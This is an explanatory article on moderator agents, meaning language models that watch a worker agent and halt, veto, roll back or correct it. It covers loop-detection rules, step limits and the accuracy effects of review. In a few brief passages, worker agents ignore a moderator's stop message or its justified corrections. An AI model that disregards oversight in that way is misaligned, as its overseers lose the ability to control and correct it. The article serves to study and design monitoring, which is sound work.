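# Moderator Agents: Using a Second Language-Model Agent to Catch and Correct Another's Errors

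## What a moderator agent is and where the idea came from

A moderator agent is a language-model agent that oversees another one, called the worker. The worker does a task, such as fixing a bug, planning a trip or answering a research question. The moderator follows the worker's progress or reviews its output, and it can intervene, for example by halting a run that keeps repeating the same steps or sending back an answer that looks wrong. The worker has no such power over the moderator. Developers build these pairs because agents often fail to notice their own mistakes.

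### Agents and how they go wrong

A large language model takes in text and puts out text. Fortune (2023) described an early agent program, BabyAGI, as software that turns a model which "normally just outputs words" into an assistant that takes actions across the internet. This takes only ordinary software, which gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as web search or a command line. The model outputs a request to use one of the tools. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and prompts the model again, and the model picks its next step based on the whole conversation. This continues until the model signals that the task is finished or the software ends the run.

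Developers call the software around the model the harness. According to Modular's *Agent harnesses*, it maintains the conversation state, makes tools available, executes approved actions, returns the results and determines whether to prompt the model again. *What is an agent harness?* compares definitions and finds that usage has not converged on what the harness includes. The definitions share the idea that the model only outputs requests for actions, which the harness carries out.

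An agent of this kind reads its own earlier output at every step, so an early mistake can affect every later one. If it wrongly concludes at step 3 that a file does not exist, that conclusion is still in the conversation at step 20, where it looks like an established fact. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, its chance of completing $n$ steps without a mistake is $p^n$. At 99% per step, it completes a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

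Real runs can go better than this because an agent may notice and repair a mistake, or worse because one mistake can make another more likely. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes an experiment by the computer scientist Stephane Ross, who trained a neural network to play a racing game by copying his own driving. Ross drove well and stayed near the middle of the road, so the training data had few examples of how to recover from the edge. Once the network drifted a little, it faced situations unlike those it was trained on and was more likely to err again, until the car left the track. The article suggests that mistakes by early language-model agents compounded in much the same way.

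An agent is in a loop when it repeats actions or messages without making progress. This probably happens because the conversation looks much the same after a failed action as it did before, so the model tends to choose the same action again. On a long run, older steps may also drop out of the text the model can process at once, and the agent then starts to redo work it has already done.

### Privilege, and three roles without it

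A privilege is an action affecting the worker that the harness lets the moderator take. Examples are pausing a run, vetoing a tool call before it executes, rolling files back to an earlier state, and stopping the run permanently.

Instructions alone cannot give a model authority over another. A model told that it is the supervisor will write like one, but the harness determines what effect its words have. When the moderator writes "stop", the worker may carry on if the harness only pastes the word into its conversation, but the run ends if the harness responds by no longer prompting the worker. Authority also doesn't depend on ability, so a small, cheap model can have the power to stop a much stronger one.

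Several other arrangements put a second model next to a worker and are easily confused with moderation. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise over a number of rounds. They are equals, and the outcome depends on agreement or a vote, so an agent that spots an error has to persuade the others. Becker (2024), in *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, used a decision rule of this kind for discussions among three agents. For the first five turns, all three had to agree on a draft. After that, a majority was enough, and if there was still no agreement after seven turns, the latest draft became the answer.

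An adviser offers guidance that the worker may ignore. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) comes close to this role. It pairs a cheaper model, Sonnet or Haiku, with the more capable Opus. The cheaper model runs the task from end to end and consults Opus when it reaches a decision it cannot reasonably resolve. Opus reads the full conversation and produces a plan or a correction, and the cheaper model then continues with the task. According to LiteLLM's documentation, Opus's response is typically 400 to 700 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Because the worker must start the exchange, it will not ask for help if it has not detected that it is stuck, which is when a loop does the most damage.

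A judge scores a finished answer. Understanding AI gives the example of Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a training method in which a judge model assesses whether another model's output fits a written list of principles. The training algorithm then rewards or penalises the output. The judge can mark an answer down, but it cannot redirect the work that led to it.

However, a judge that can veto answers is a moderator, though one that acts only at the end. It has this veto if the harness holds back every answer until the judge passes it and returns the failures to the worker for another attempt.

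### From the B-brain to the Supervisor Agent

The idea of one process watching another for loops is older than language models. In section 6.4, *B-Brains*, of *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky imagined a mind in two parts. The A-brain senses and acts on the outside world. The B-brain has no connection to that world and can only observe and influence the A-brain. Repetition was the first pattern Minsky listed that the B-brain might learn to recognise. If the A-brain appeared to be repeating itself, the B-brain would make it stop and do something else.

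Minsky thought B could be useful without understanding A's goals, much as a management consultant can assess a client without mastering the client's profession. Such a watcher might work across many tasks because, as Singh (2003) notes in *Examining the Society of Mind*, "looping" and "meandering" can occur in any problem-solving method that involves search.

Minsky also saw that a watcher could do harm. A B-brain that knows nothing of arithmetic may mistake adding up a long column of numbers for a loop, because the work is repetitive, and interfere. This is a false alarm, an intervention against work that was going well. He also warned that the whole system might become unstable if A and B watched each other too closely. Minsky was writing about the human mind, and Singh noted that few people had tried to implement much of the theory.

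The practical need for moderator agents arose in spring 2023. Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT on 30 March, weeks after GPT-4 came out, and BabyAGI appeared at about the same time. Both programs prompted GPT-4 repeatedly. The first prompt gave it a goal, such as making a seven-day meal plan, and asked for a to-do list. Later prompts asked it to do the items one by one.

GPT-4 could usually write a sensible list but had trouble working through it. Understanding AI cites an early reviewer who found that BabyAGI kept changing the first task instead of moving on to the second. Auto-GPT became known for getting stuck in loops, which wasted money as well as time, since every step was a paid call to GPT-4. One user advised watching the program in case it got caught in a loop. The essay *On AutoGPT* repeated the advice and called the problem "easy enough to fix".

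Most users had abandoned both programs by the end of 2023. Agents that could reliably complete long assignments began to appear in the second half of 2024, which Understanding AI attributes to better models and a change in how companies trained them. Auto-GPT's record explains why people wanted a moderator, but it is a poor guide to how often current agents get stuck in loops.

Talebirad and Nadiri (2023), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration*, proposed in June of that year to give the watching to another agent. They describe each agent $i$ by five properties:

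$$A_i = (L_i, R_i, S_i, C_i, H_i)$$

$L_i$ is the language model with its settings, $R_i$ is the agent's role, and $S_i$ is its current state, meaning what it knows and what it is working on. $C_i$ records whether it may create new agents, and $H_i$ is the set of agents it may halt. A moderator $m$ has one-way authority over a worker $w$ when $w \in H_m$ and $m \notin H_w$. Role and authority are separate entries, so a designer can call an agent a supervisor and leave its $H_i$ empty. Halting is the only power over other agents that has its own entry, and there is none for vetoes or rollbacks.

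Of the several roles the paper sketches on this basis, the closest to a moderator is the "Supervisor Agent", which follows the main agent's progress and task list and gives feedback. If a review of recent activity shows that the main agent is stuck in a loop or has strayed from its task, the supervisor can halt and redirect it. Talebirad and Nadiri suggest this as a remedy for such problems in Auto-GPT.

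Their "oracle agent" keeps no memory and responds only to its current input. It can criticise another agent's response or screen a sensitive action for signs of malice, but it could recognise a loop only if its input included the history of the run. They also propose a dedicated agent to verify another agent's answers and catch hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). This agent may correct the output itself rather than only give advice.

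In this design, an agent can give an agent it creates only the properties it has itself, and it must be able to halt any agent it creates. Read strictly, these rules prevent a worker from creating an effective moderator for itself. The worker could shut the moderator down, and the moderator would have no authority over the worker unless the worker could already halt itself. The moderator's authority therefore has to come from the person who designs the system.

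Talebirad and Nadiri are vaguer about enforcement. They write that the other agent "would immediately stop" when it receives a halt signal or message, but they do not specify what makes it stop.

The authors did not test any of this, so the paper is best read as a specification. Its case studies, which the abstract describes as demonstrations of the framework, show only how Auto-GPT, BabyAGI and other systems would look in the new notation. They do not compare runs with and without a supervisor, or count loops or errors. The authors write that a supervisor can "potentially" mitigate Auto-GPT's failure to notice that it is stuck, and they list the evaluation of such systems among the open problems.

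Other researchers were by then using central agents for a variety of jobs. Becker reviewed 20 studies of multi-agent systems from 2022 to 2024 and gave the name "moderator" to any agent with a centralised role in a discussion. He found five functions:

- A draft proposer condenses the other agents' ideas into a draft meant to satisfy as many of them as possible, without a say in the decision.
- A turn manager picks which specialised agent to consult next and can bring in more of them.
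- A moderator that gives policy feedback checks that the agents keep to their guidelines. In one system it made sure that they did not forget their assigned personalities.
- A task specifier turns the user's request into more precise instructions before the discussion starts.
- A state classifier determines whether a discussion is still going on, has finished or is unlikely to end in agreement.

The state classifier is the closest of these to a loop-breaker, since it can identify a discussion that is making no progress. None of the five is meant to check whether an answer is correct. Becker assigns that work to the critics and judges that some systems use to choose a final answer. His moderators also manage conversations between agents that have little contact with an outside environment, so a bad turn wastes some text and computing time. Vetoes and rollbacks start to matter when a moderator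 oversees a worker that can delete files or send payments.

### Another character or another model

People who recommend a second agent often want it to be different from the first, which can mean two things. The moderator may use the same model with a different persona, which is a role or personality assigned by its instructions, such as a sceptical auditor. Or it may run on a different model, which has different parameters and, if it comes from another developer, different training data and methods.

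Talebirad and Nadiri list model and role as separate properties, and Becker does the same with model and persona. But when Talebirad and Nadiri argue that "diversity in a system enhances performance", they do not say whether the model or the role has to vary.

Whether the moderator is the same model as the worker or a different one matters because of shared errors, the tasks that both get wrong. Suppose a worker calls a function the way an old version of a programming library required, because its training data predates the change. The same model playing an auditor has learned the same outdated rule. Playing an auditor might make it more inclined to look up the documentation, but adds no knowledge. A model from another developer may have learned the new rule, or the old one from the same web pages. Experiments are needed to measure how often each happens.

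Existing set-ups differentiate their agents by character, model or information. Becker ran all his discussions on one model, Llama 3 70B, and gave the agents different expert personas, so his agents differ in character alone. Anthropic's advisor strategy uses two different models from the same family, but the adviser is also the stronger one. If the pair does well, that extra strength may be the whole reason. A moderator can also have different information from the agent it checks. Talebirad and Nadiri suggest pairing an agent that has memory with one that has internet access. If the second agent catches an error by looking something up, that is little evidence about the effect of its character or model.

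Adding a second model and giving the first one a new persona are therefore separate changes, and results for one are not evidence about the other.

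## How a moderator detects loops and intervenes

A moderator is idle for most of a run. The harness records the worker's steps, calls the moderator when a trigger fires, and carries out the moderator's decision. This process is the same regardless of the moderator's character or underlying model.

### One cycle, from action to enforcement

A cycle starts when the worker requests an action, such as running a test. The harness either runs the action at once or holds it until the moderator has reviewed it. The harness then logs the tool's name, the arguments, the result and usually the time. The log is separate from the worker's conversation, so it still holds every step if the harness later shortens that conversation to save space.

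A trigger is ordinary code that determines whether to call the moderator. It may fire when a detector flags a possible loop, when the run reaches a checkpoint (such as every tenth step or just before a payment), or when the worker submits a finished answer. Loop detection alone misses many failures, since an agent can repair the wrong function without repeating itself. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested LivePlan, a monitor that gives guidance when an agent's actions match predefined patterns. The agent failed 152 of 300 bug-fixing tasks, and in 35 of those failures its actions matched no pattern. Two experts read the 35 runs and found that the agent had changed the wrong code, written a faulty fix or repaired only part of the bug.

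Once called, the moderator reads the task and the evidence and returns a verdict. Five verdicts cover most designs:

- **Continue.** The harness runs the action it was holding, or simply prompts the worker for its next step.
- **Correct.** The harness adds the moderator's instruction to the worker's conversation. It may also discard the action the worker has just proposed and ask for another.
- **Roll back.** The harness restores the files to an earlier state, which it can only do if it has been saving copies. The abandoned steps should leave the conversation too, or the worker will go on reading its own mistake. No rollback can unsend an email.
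- **Stop.** The harness ends the run for good.
- **Ask a human.** The harness pauses the run and waits for someone to answer.

Every verdict except "continue" uses a privilege, and a mistake does more harm with some privileges than with others. An unnecessary pause wastes a few minutes, while an unnecessary stop can throw away hours of work.

The harness keeps logging after it enforces the verdict, so it can also check whether the intervention worked. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026), a study of how coding agents use their tools, a model reads up to eight steps before a suspected loop and three after it, and judges whether the agent was stuck in a loop and whether it made a real correction afterwards.

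### Finding a repeated pattern

A loop detector needs a definition of repetition that a program can check. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) strictly defines a looping action as a step that repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. A repeated call that returns something new does not count.

By this measure, loops are common, at least in small models. Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, looped in 29.0% of its runs on CodeGym, a set of tasks that need many tool calls. The figure rose to 57.3% when the harness replaced older steps with a summary. In another test, on 300 histories, Qwen3-8B repeated the latest call in 48.8% of samples when the record of that call was deleted and in 3.3% when it was kept. This fits the idea that agents redo work they can no longer see.

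Across six models working from summaries, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. Hard tasks may cause both the looping and the failure, so we can't infer from this gap how many failures breaking loops would prevent.

The definition marks single repeated steps. To find a cycle of several steps, a detector can search the end of the log for a block that repeats:

1. After each step $t$, put the tool call $a_t$ into a standard form, so that spacing and the order of arguments make no difference. Store it with its result $o_t$ as one entry, $x_t = (a_t, o_t)$.
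2. Keep the most recent $W$ entries, for example 20.
3. Choose the number of repetitions $k$ that should count as a loop. For each cycle length $p = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ up to $W/k$, test whether the last $k$ blocks of $p$ entries are identical. They are if $x_{t-i} = x_{t-i-p}$ for every $i$ from $0$ to $(k-1)p - 1$.
4. Flag a loop at the smallest $p$ that passes. If none passes, let the worker carry on.

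Suppose an agent is trying to start a web server. Action A opens the settings file, which always has the same contents. Action B starts the server, which always fails because another program is using the port. The log contains A B A B A B, and $k$ is 3.

With $p = 1$, the detector compares step 6 (B) with step 5 (A) and finds no match. With $p = 2$, it compares step 6 with step 4, step 5 with step 3, step 4 with step 2, and step 3 with step 1. All four pairs match, so it flags a cycle of two steps repeated three times. With $k = 2$, it would have flagged the loop at step 4, but it would also interrupt agents that were only checking something twice.

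Working harnesses mostly use simpler rules. OpenDev, a coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), turns each tool name and its arguments into a short code. It acts when the same code appears a third time within the 20 most recent calls, whatever the calls returned. The documentation of OpenHands, another coding agent, lists a threshold for each pattern: four identical actions with identical results, three identical actions that end in errors, three messages in a row without progress, and six cycles of two alternating steps. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) inserts a reminder at the fifth identical call in a row. Changing any argument resets the count.

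These rules treat the web-server loop very differently.

| Rule | What has to repeat | When it flags A B A B A B |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One call with its result, anywhere earlier in the run | Step 3 |
| OpenDev | One call, three times in the last 20 | Step 5, before the call runs |
| Cycle search with $k = 3$ | A block of calls and results, three times | Step 6 |
| OpenHands | Two alternating steps, six cycles | Step 12, if the pattern goes on |
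| *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* | One call, five times in a row | Never |

Chen and colleagues use their rule to measure loops and collect training data, so an early flag does little harm. There is more reason to wait when the harness will interrupt the worker.

### Reworded repetition and legitimate waiting

Exact matching misses repetition when the worker changes its wording. Searches for "leap year bug date parser" and "date parser fails on leap years" will probably return the same pages, but exact matching counts them as different calls. OpenHands includes the agent's written reasoning when it compares actions, so it may miss even an identical command if the agent explains it differently the second time.

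Looser matching helps somewhat. *AgentLoop* (2026) describes a controller that checks how similar successive calls and results are. *CANDID* (2026), which deals with agents that operate a computer through its screen, treats clicks as the same if they land within a set distance of each other. But similarity is a poor measure of progress. The commands that run `test_leap_day` and `test_leap_year` differ by a few letters, but the tests may check different things.

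Some designs ask a model whether the worker is making progress. The judge in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* looks for sequences of actions that are equivalent in meaning and lead back to nearly the same state without yielding information. A model can recognise that two searches are equivalent, but it can also be wrong, and every call to it costs money, so a cheap rule often runs first. In *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a system for cutting the cost of coding agents, a model judges whether the agent is stuck only after a rule flags a possible loop. The prompt tells the model to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress.

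*CANDID* uses the same two stages but leaves the rule's evidence out of the second-stage prompt, because a model given the statement "the detector found a loop" may simply repeat that conclusion. The model must judge independently whether the proposed action would continue a loop without progress.

A moderator can also make the opposite mistake and flag useful repetition. An agent waiting for a long build may check its status every minute and get "running" twenty times. This meets the strict definition of a loop, but the agent is right to wait. Changing the status line to "running, 40% done" would be enough to change the detector's result. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, lets developers exempt such tools. They can define "the same call" separately for each tool and skip the comparison for particular calls. An exempt tool still needs a time limit in case the build has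 hung.

Loops are harder to detect when an agent runs tests, because a coding agent, like a programmer, should rerun the same test after every edit. OpenDev's rule, as described, would count three runs of one test among 20 calls as a loop even if the agent had changed the code each time. Comparing results helps only when the results change. If a second edit leaves the test failing with the same message, the agent has learned that the edit didn't work, but under the strict definition it has learned nothing. One remedy is to store a fingerprint of the project's files in each log entry, so that the same test on different code becomes a different entry. The detector would then miss an agent making endless useless edits, and a model would have to judge the agent's progress. Needless interventions also do harm, which is covered in "When a second check raises accuracy".

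### Step limits and the infinite-loop study

With a fixed step limit, the harness counts the worker's steps and ends the run at, say, 50. This requires neither a second agent nor a comparison of log entries. It caps the cost of the run and eventually stops every kind of loop, including those that no detector would recognise.

However, a step count doesn't measure progress. With a limit of 50 steps, a worker that starts looping at step 10 wastes another 40, and a worker that needs 55 loses its work just before finishing. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) makes this criticism of writer-and-critic pairs, where a fixed limit lets easy inputs run too long and cuts off hard ones. It proposes halting when successive drafts stop changing in meaning and their measured quality stops rising. *AgentLoop* also limits the number of rounds, but its controller can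 end a run by having the model write an answer from the evidence collected so far.

Most agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, already offer some form of limit, but developers sometimes leave it out or put it in the wrong place. Hou, Wang and colleagues showed this in *When Agents Do Not Stop* (July 2026), where they looked for what they call infinite agentic loops, in which a program can keep calling models or tools with nothing to guarantee that it ends.

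IAL-Scan looks for loops that lack a limit by analysing source code without running it. It converts a project into a graph of its model calls, tool calls, stored messages and the conditions that control repetition. It searches the graph for closed paths that repeatedly reach something costly or keep adding to the stored messages, and checks whether a limit covers the whole path. A condition such as "continue while the model requests a tool" does not count as a limit, because the model's output determines whether the loop ever ends.

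The researchers scanned 6,549 public Python projects built with eight frameworks. The graph analysis produced 340 candidates, which a language model, GPT-5.5, reduced to 74. Two of the authors reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. All 68 lacked a firm limit on the repeated path:

| Repeated path | Missing limit | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or a rejected output | Cap on retries | 17 |
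| Calling tools for as long as the model asks | Cap on tool calls | 16 |
| Conversation between agents | Cap on turns | 14 |
| Cycle in a predefined workflow | Effective limit on the cycle | 9 |
| Messages that set off further processing | Limit on re-entry | 7 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation by another agent | Limit on the outer cycle | 5 |

One of the confirmed cases is an assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty reply, the program adds a message asking for a real one and tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Each attempt makes the conversation longer and therefore more expensive.

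The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those scanned. The true share is probably higher, since a later check found seven failures that IAL-Scan missed, and the tool does not check for agents that make no progress within their limits. The count also depends on the model that filtered the candidates, which kept 64 and 60 of the 68 in two repeat runs. These are places where a program could run forever, but Hou and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

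Adding a moderator can create a loop that existing limits don't cover, because a limit inside one part of a program may not apply to the cycle around it. If a worker can take up to 50 steps per attempt but the moderator can send the worker's answer back any number of times, the run may never end even though each attempt does.

### What the moderator reads, and how often

The full transcript gives the moderator the most to go on. It can see that a worker never ran the tests it claims to have run, or that it settled on a wrong idea early and never questioned it. The cost is reading time. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens and the run lasts 100 steps. A moderator that rereads everything after each step processes

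$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 100) = 5{,}050{,}000$$

tokens, although the transcript itself has only 100,000. Reading everything at every tenth step brings this down to 550,000. A moderator that reads only the steps since its last check processes about 100,000, but may miss a connection with something much earlier.

Showing the moderator only the finished result takes even less compute. It also hides the worker's justification, which may make the moderator less likely to accept a bad argument. But the moderator then cannot break a loop, because a looping worker has not yet produced a result.

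The judge in *TokenEconomizer* gets a digest of running totals and the last 24 actions, including commands, names of edited files and error signatures. This is enough to recognise a worker retrying the same repair. The judge cannot tell whether the repair is correct, because it does not see the contents of the files or the text of the task.

How often the moderator should check depends on how well the worker is doing. Wang and colleagues found this when they had GPT-5.2 oversee a coding agent running on the smaller GPT-5-mini. They first let the agent attempt all 300 tasks alone and sorted the tasks by whether it had solved them. Then they reran the tasks with GPT-5.2 checking every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps.

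On the 155 tasks the agent had failed alone, it solved 37 (23.87%) with a check every 3 steps and 22 (14.19%) with a check every 15. It might have solved some of these on a second try without any monitor, so the difference between the intervals is better evidence of the monitor's effect than either figure alone. More frequent checks used about 0.70 million tokens per task, compared with 0.49 million. On the 145 tasks the agent had solved alone, success stayed at 88% or higher at every interval, and frequent checks mostly increased token use.

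Nobody knows in advance which kind of run they have. Cadence, the system that Wang and colleagues built, therefore adjusts the interval as it goes. If the monitor finds nothing serious, the interval $I$ grows by a fixed amount $\delta$ up to a maximum:

$$I \leftarrow \min(I + \delta,\ I_{\max})$$

After a serious problem, the interval between checks drops back to its starting value. Lengthening the interval during healthy runs saves money, but a worker that goes wrong after a long good stretch has more time to do damage before the next check. Risky actions, such as deleting a database, need their own checkpoint whatever the interval.

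### Advice, vetoes and the form of a verdict

Advice is the mildest intervention. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that watches a coding agent for misbehaviour and offers guidance to bring it back on course. The agent can ignore wrong guidance, but it can also ignore correct guidance.

*RADAgent* (2026) reports on an agent that runs DNA-sequencing analyses. When the agent repeated a tool call, the harness sent a message telling it to stop and summarise its results. This message appeared 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop in 12 cases. In the other two, the agent carried on until it hit the cap on calls. Fourteen cases are too few for a reliable success rate, but the two failures show why a harness that sends such messages also needs a hard limit.

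A binding veto works even if the worker disagrees, but it also means that a moderator's mistake blocks good work. Blocking an action also doesn't give the worker a better idea. Chen and colleagues tested a filter that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead. With the filter, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without it (69.8%), and the share of tasks it solved rose by only a fraction of a percentage point, if at all. A useful veto should therefore come with an instruction about what to try next.

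Many designs warn the worker first and intervene more forcefully if the loop continues. When OpenDev first detects a loop, it skips the repeated call and adds a warning to the conversation. If the worker tries the call again, the harness pauses the run and asks the user whether to allow it. Cadence chooses between two levels of intervention at each check. "Advisory" lets the proposed step run and adds guidance for later, while "replacement" discards the step before it runs and has the worker write another. Replacement requires the monitor to read each step before it runs, so the worker must wait for every check. "Experiments that interrupt agents during a task" covers the measured effects of rollback.

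The moderator must also give its verdict in a form that the harness can act on. Ordinary code cannot determine whether "I have some doubts about this approach" means the worker should stop, but it can read a fixed field in a structured verdict. *TokenEconomizer*'s judge, for example, returns whether the agent is stuck, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason. The harness can then intervene only when the confidence is high, although a model's self-reported confidence may be badly calibrated. Fixed categories lose detail, so it makes sense for the moderator to return both a structured verdict for the harness and a free-text instruction for the worker.

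A moderator model sometimes returns its verdict in the wrong format, so the harness needs a default action. Continuing leaves the worker without oversight, while pausing means that a missing bracket can hold up the job. Asking the model again until the format is right can create an infinite loop, as happened in one of the projects in the study by Hou and colleagues.

### Disagreements and retry caps

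Eventually the worker will keep defending an answer that the moderator keeps rejecting. Letting the moderator decide is quick, but its errors then go uncorrected. If the worker can overrule the moderator, the veto is only advice. When the dispute can be tested, the harness can run a test, though someone has to build it and it may be wrong. A human can settle the remaining disputes, but the run has to wait, and someone who gets too many questions may start approving them without reading. OpenRouter offers another option, in which a stronger model takes over for one turn and then hands back to the cheaper one.

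Without a cap on rounds, the two agents can get stuck in a loop in which the moderator keeps rejecting an answer and the worker keeps returning much the same one. The moderator can't be relied on to notice this, for the same reasons the worker can't, so the harness has to count the rounds. If each attempt may take up to $N$ steps and the moderator may send the work back $R$ times, the worker takes at most $N(R+1)$ steps, or 150 for 50 steps and two returns. OpenRouter similarly caps how many times a stronger model can step in during a conversation, and the count carries over if the user pauses and resumes.

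*LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of agents limited to two rounds of checking. A code agent reads a plain-English description of an area with obstacles and writes the code that a route-planning program needs. A checker agent, running on the same model with different instructions, compares the code with the description and either approves the code or explains the mismatch and sends it back. If the code is still wrong after two rounds, it does not run, and the user gets the checker's explanation.

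Bayat and colleagues kept the cap this low because longer exchanges sometimes ended with wrong code that looked valid enough to pass the checker.

The test used 60 descriptions, three versions each of 20 problems. The code agent alone produced correct code for 34, and the code agent and checker together did so for 39. Five more successes in one set of runs could be partly luck. The larger change was that only a few wrong programs went ahead with the checker, whereas all of them did without it.

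Limiting retries also reduces the chance that the checker eventually approves a wrong answer. Suppose a worker cannot solve a task and the checker wrongly approves a bad answer 10% of the time, independently in each round. The chance that a bad answer gets through is 19% after two rounds and 65% after ten. However, a low cap also abandons tasks that the worker would have solved with more attempts.

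*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) proposes a fixed order for recovering from a failure. The agent first retries the failed step, then changes the part of the plan around it, and writes a new plan only if both fail. This keeps it from rewriting its whole plan after every setback. The paper is a design proposal with no experiments, so whether the order helps in practice is an open question.

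### A failing test, from detection to recovery

In the following invented trace, a coding agent has to make `test_leap_day` pass in a date-handling library. The detector flags three identical entries in a row.

| Step | Worker's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `dates.py` | Contents of the file |
| 2 | Edit `dates.py` | Saved |
| 3 | Run `test_leap_day` | Fails, with an error in `legacy/dates.py`, line 40 |
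| 4 | Run `test_leap_day` | Same failure |
| 5 | Run `test_leap_day` | Same failure |

Step 3 is good practice, since the worker has just changed the code. Running the test once more is reasonable too, because some tests fail at random. By step 5 the log has three identical entries with no edit between them. The cycle search finds a match at $p = 1$, and the harness pauses the run.

At this point, a harness could intervene without a second model. The harness in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) uses only the execution record to detect when the same attempt has produced the same failure. It then notifies the agent of the repeated failure and prompts it to take a different action. That might be enough here, but it might also lead the worker to edit `dates.py` again, which would not help.

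In a system with a moderator, the harness sends the moderator the task, the five log entries and the edit from step 2. The moderator compares the edit with the error message and finds that the worker changed one file while the failure comes from another. It returns the verdict "correct" and instructs the worker to read `legacy/dates.py` before running the test again.

The harness adds the instruction to the worker's conversation and blocks further runs of `test_leap_day` until a file has changed. It also records that it has used one of the two interventions it allows for this problem. If the worker ignores the instruction and requests the test, the harness blocks the run and calls the moderator a second time. After that, it would hand the problem to the developer.

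| Step | Worker's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Read `legacy/dates.py` | Contents, including an old leap-year rule |
| 7 | Edit `legacy/dates.py` | Saved |
| 8 | Run `test_leap_day` | Passes |

The result at step 8 is new, so the run of identical entries ends. The worker then submits its work, which triggers the moderator again, this time to review a finished answer. The passing test covers only one case, and the edit from step 2 is still in `dates.py` and may have broken something, so the moderator asks the worker to run the library's other tests.

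## When a second check raises accuracy

A moderator that reviews finished answers can correct a wrong answer, but it can also lead the worker to abandon a right one. Whether review raises accuracy depends on how often each of these happens and on how many of the worker's initial answers are wrong.

### Accuracy after one review

Five rates determine the result:

- $p$ is the worker's accuracy before review.
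- $d$, the catch rate, is the share of wrong answers that the moderator flags.
- $r$, the repair rate, is the share of flagged wrong answers that the worker then corrects.
- $f$, the false alarm rate, is the share of right answers that the moderator flags.
- $h$ is the share of false alarms that end with the worker replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

A right answer is lost only if the moderator flags it and the revision spoils it, which has probability $fh$. A wrong answer becomes right only if the moderator flags it and the worker repairs it, which has probability $dr$. Accuracy after review is therefore

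$$p' = p(1 - fh) + (1 - p)dr$$

and review helps only if $(1-p)dr$ is greater than $pfh$.

Suppose a moderator with $d = 0.5$, $r = 0.6$, $f = 0.1$ and $h = 0.5$ checks a worker that gets 800 of 1,000 tasks right. The moderator flags 100 of the 200 wrong answers, and the worker repairs 60 of them. The moderator also flags 80 right answers, and the worker changes 40 of those to wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. If the worker starts at 95% accuracy, it repairs only 15 of its 50 wrong answers and spoils 47.5 right ones on average after false alarms, so accuracy falls to 91.75%.

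So the same moderator can help a weak worker and harm a strong one. The break-even worker accuracy is $p = dr/(dr + fh)$, or about 86% here. To break even with the 95% worker, the moderator's false alarm rate would have to drop from 10% to about 3%.

This comparison keeps the moderator's rates fixed. In practice, a strong worker's few mistakes are probably harder to spot, which lowers $d$, but a strong worker may also be better at rejecting a bad objection, which lowers $h$.

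Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, derive the same relation in terms of error and test it. Their checker is ordinary code that looks up a model's chemical claims in databases and, when a claim fails, gives the model the reference value. Of the molecular formulas the models stated, 22% were wrong. The checker caught 82% of these errors, and the models repaired 97% of the ones it caught. If false alarms do no harm, that should leave 4.5% of the formulas wrong, and the observed figure was 4%. Most of the gain came from models that made many errors. Qwen3-235B's error rate fell from 46% to 1%, while GPT-5.5's was only 1% to begin with.

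Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured the rates for language-model reviewers. The worker, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad math problems and got 52 right. Three reviewers each read all 100 solutions, and the worker had one chance to revise each solution a reviewer rejected.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers flagged | Of these, repaired | Right answers flagged | Of these, spoiled | Right after review |
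|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker's own model | 41 of 48 | 9 | 18 of 52 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 12 | 1 of 52 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 52 |

The reviewer with the highest catch rate did not produce the most correct answers. With only 100 problems, the gap between 58 and 64 could be due to chance. "Experiments comparing self-review with review by another model" covers that comparison.

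The first row also bears on how much authority a moderator should have. The worker kept its right answer after 15 of the 18 false alarms and switched to a wrong one after the other three. If it had switched to a wrong answer all 18 times, and nothing else had changed, accuracy would have dropped to 43%. But the worker also ignored nine justified rejections, so a binding veto would probably raise $r$ as well as $h$. Binding vetoes therefore suit a moderator that rarely flags right answers.

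A second check can also introduce almost as many errors as it corrects. *SIRIS* (2026) had models review their own decisions about whether to trust recommendations from a flawed simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15.

### Why a caught error may stay wrong

The repair rate depends heavily on the feedback the moderator gives the worker. When the checker built by Polat and colleagues supplied a reference value, the models repaired 80% to 97% of the errors it detected, depending on the type of claim.

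They also tried adding a detector that flagged a claim when the model gave different answers to the same question on repeated attempts, without supplying a value itself. For formation energies, a property of chemical compounds, this raised the catch rate from 19% to about 94% where the software could extract a value, but accuracy did not improve. Only 46% of the answers the models regenerated after a flag were right, and the detector also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values.

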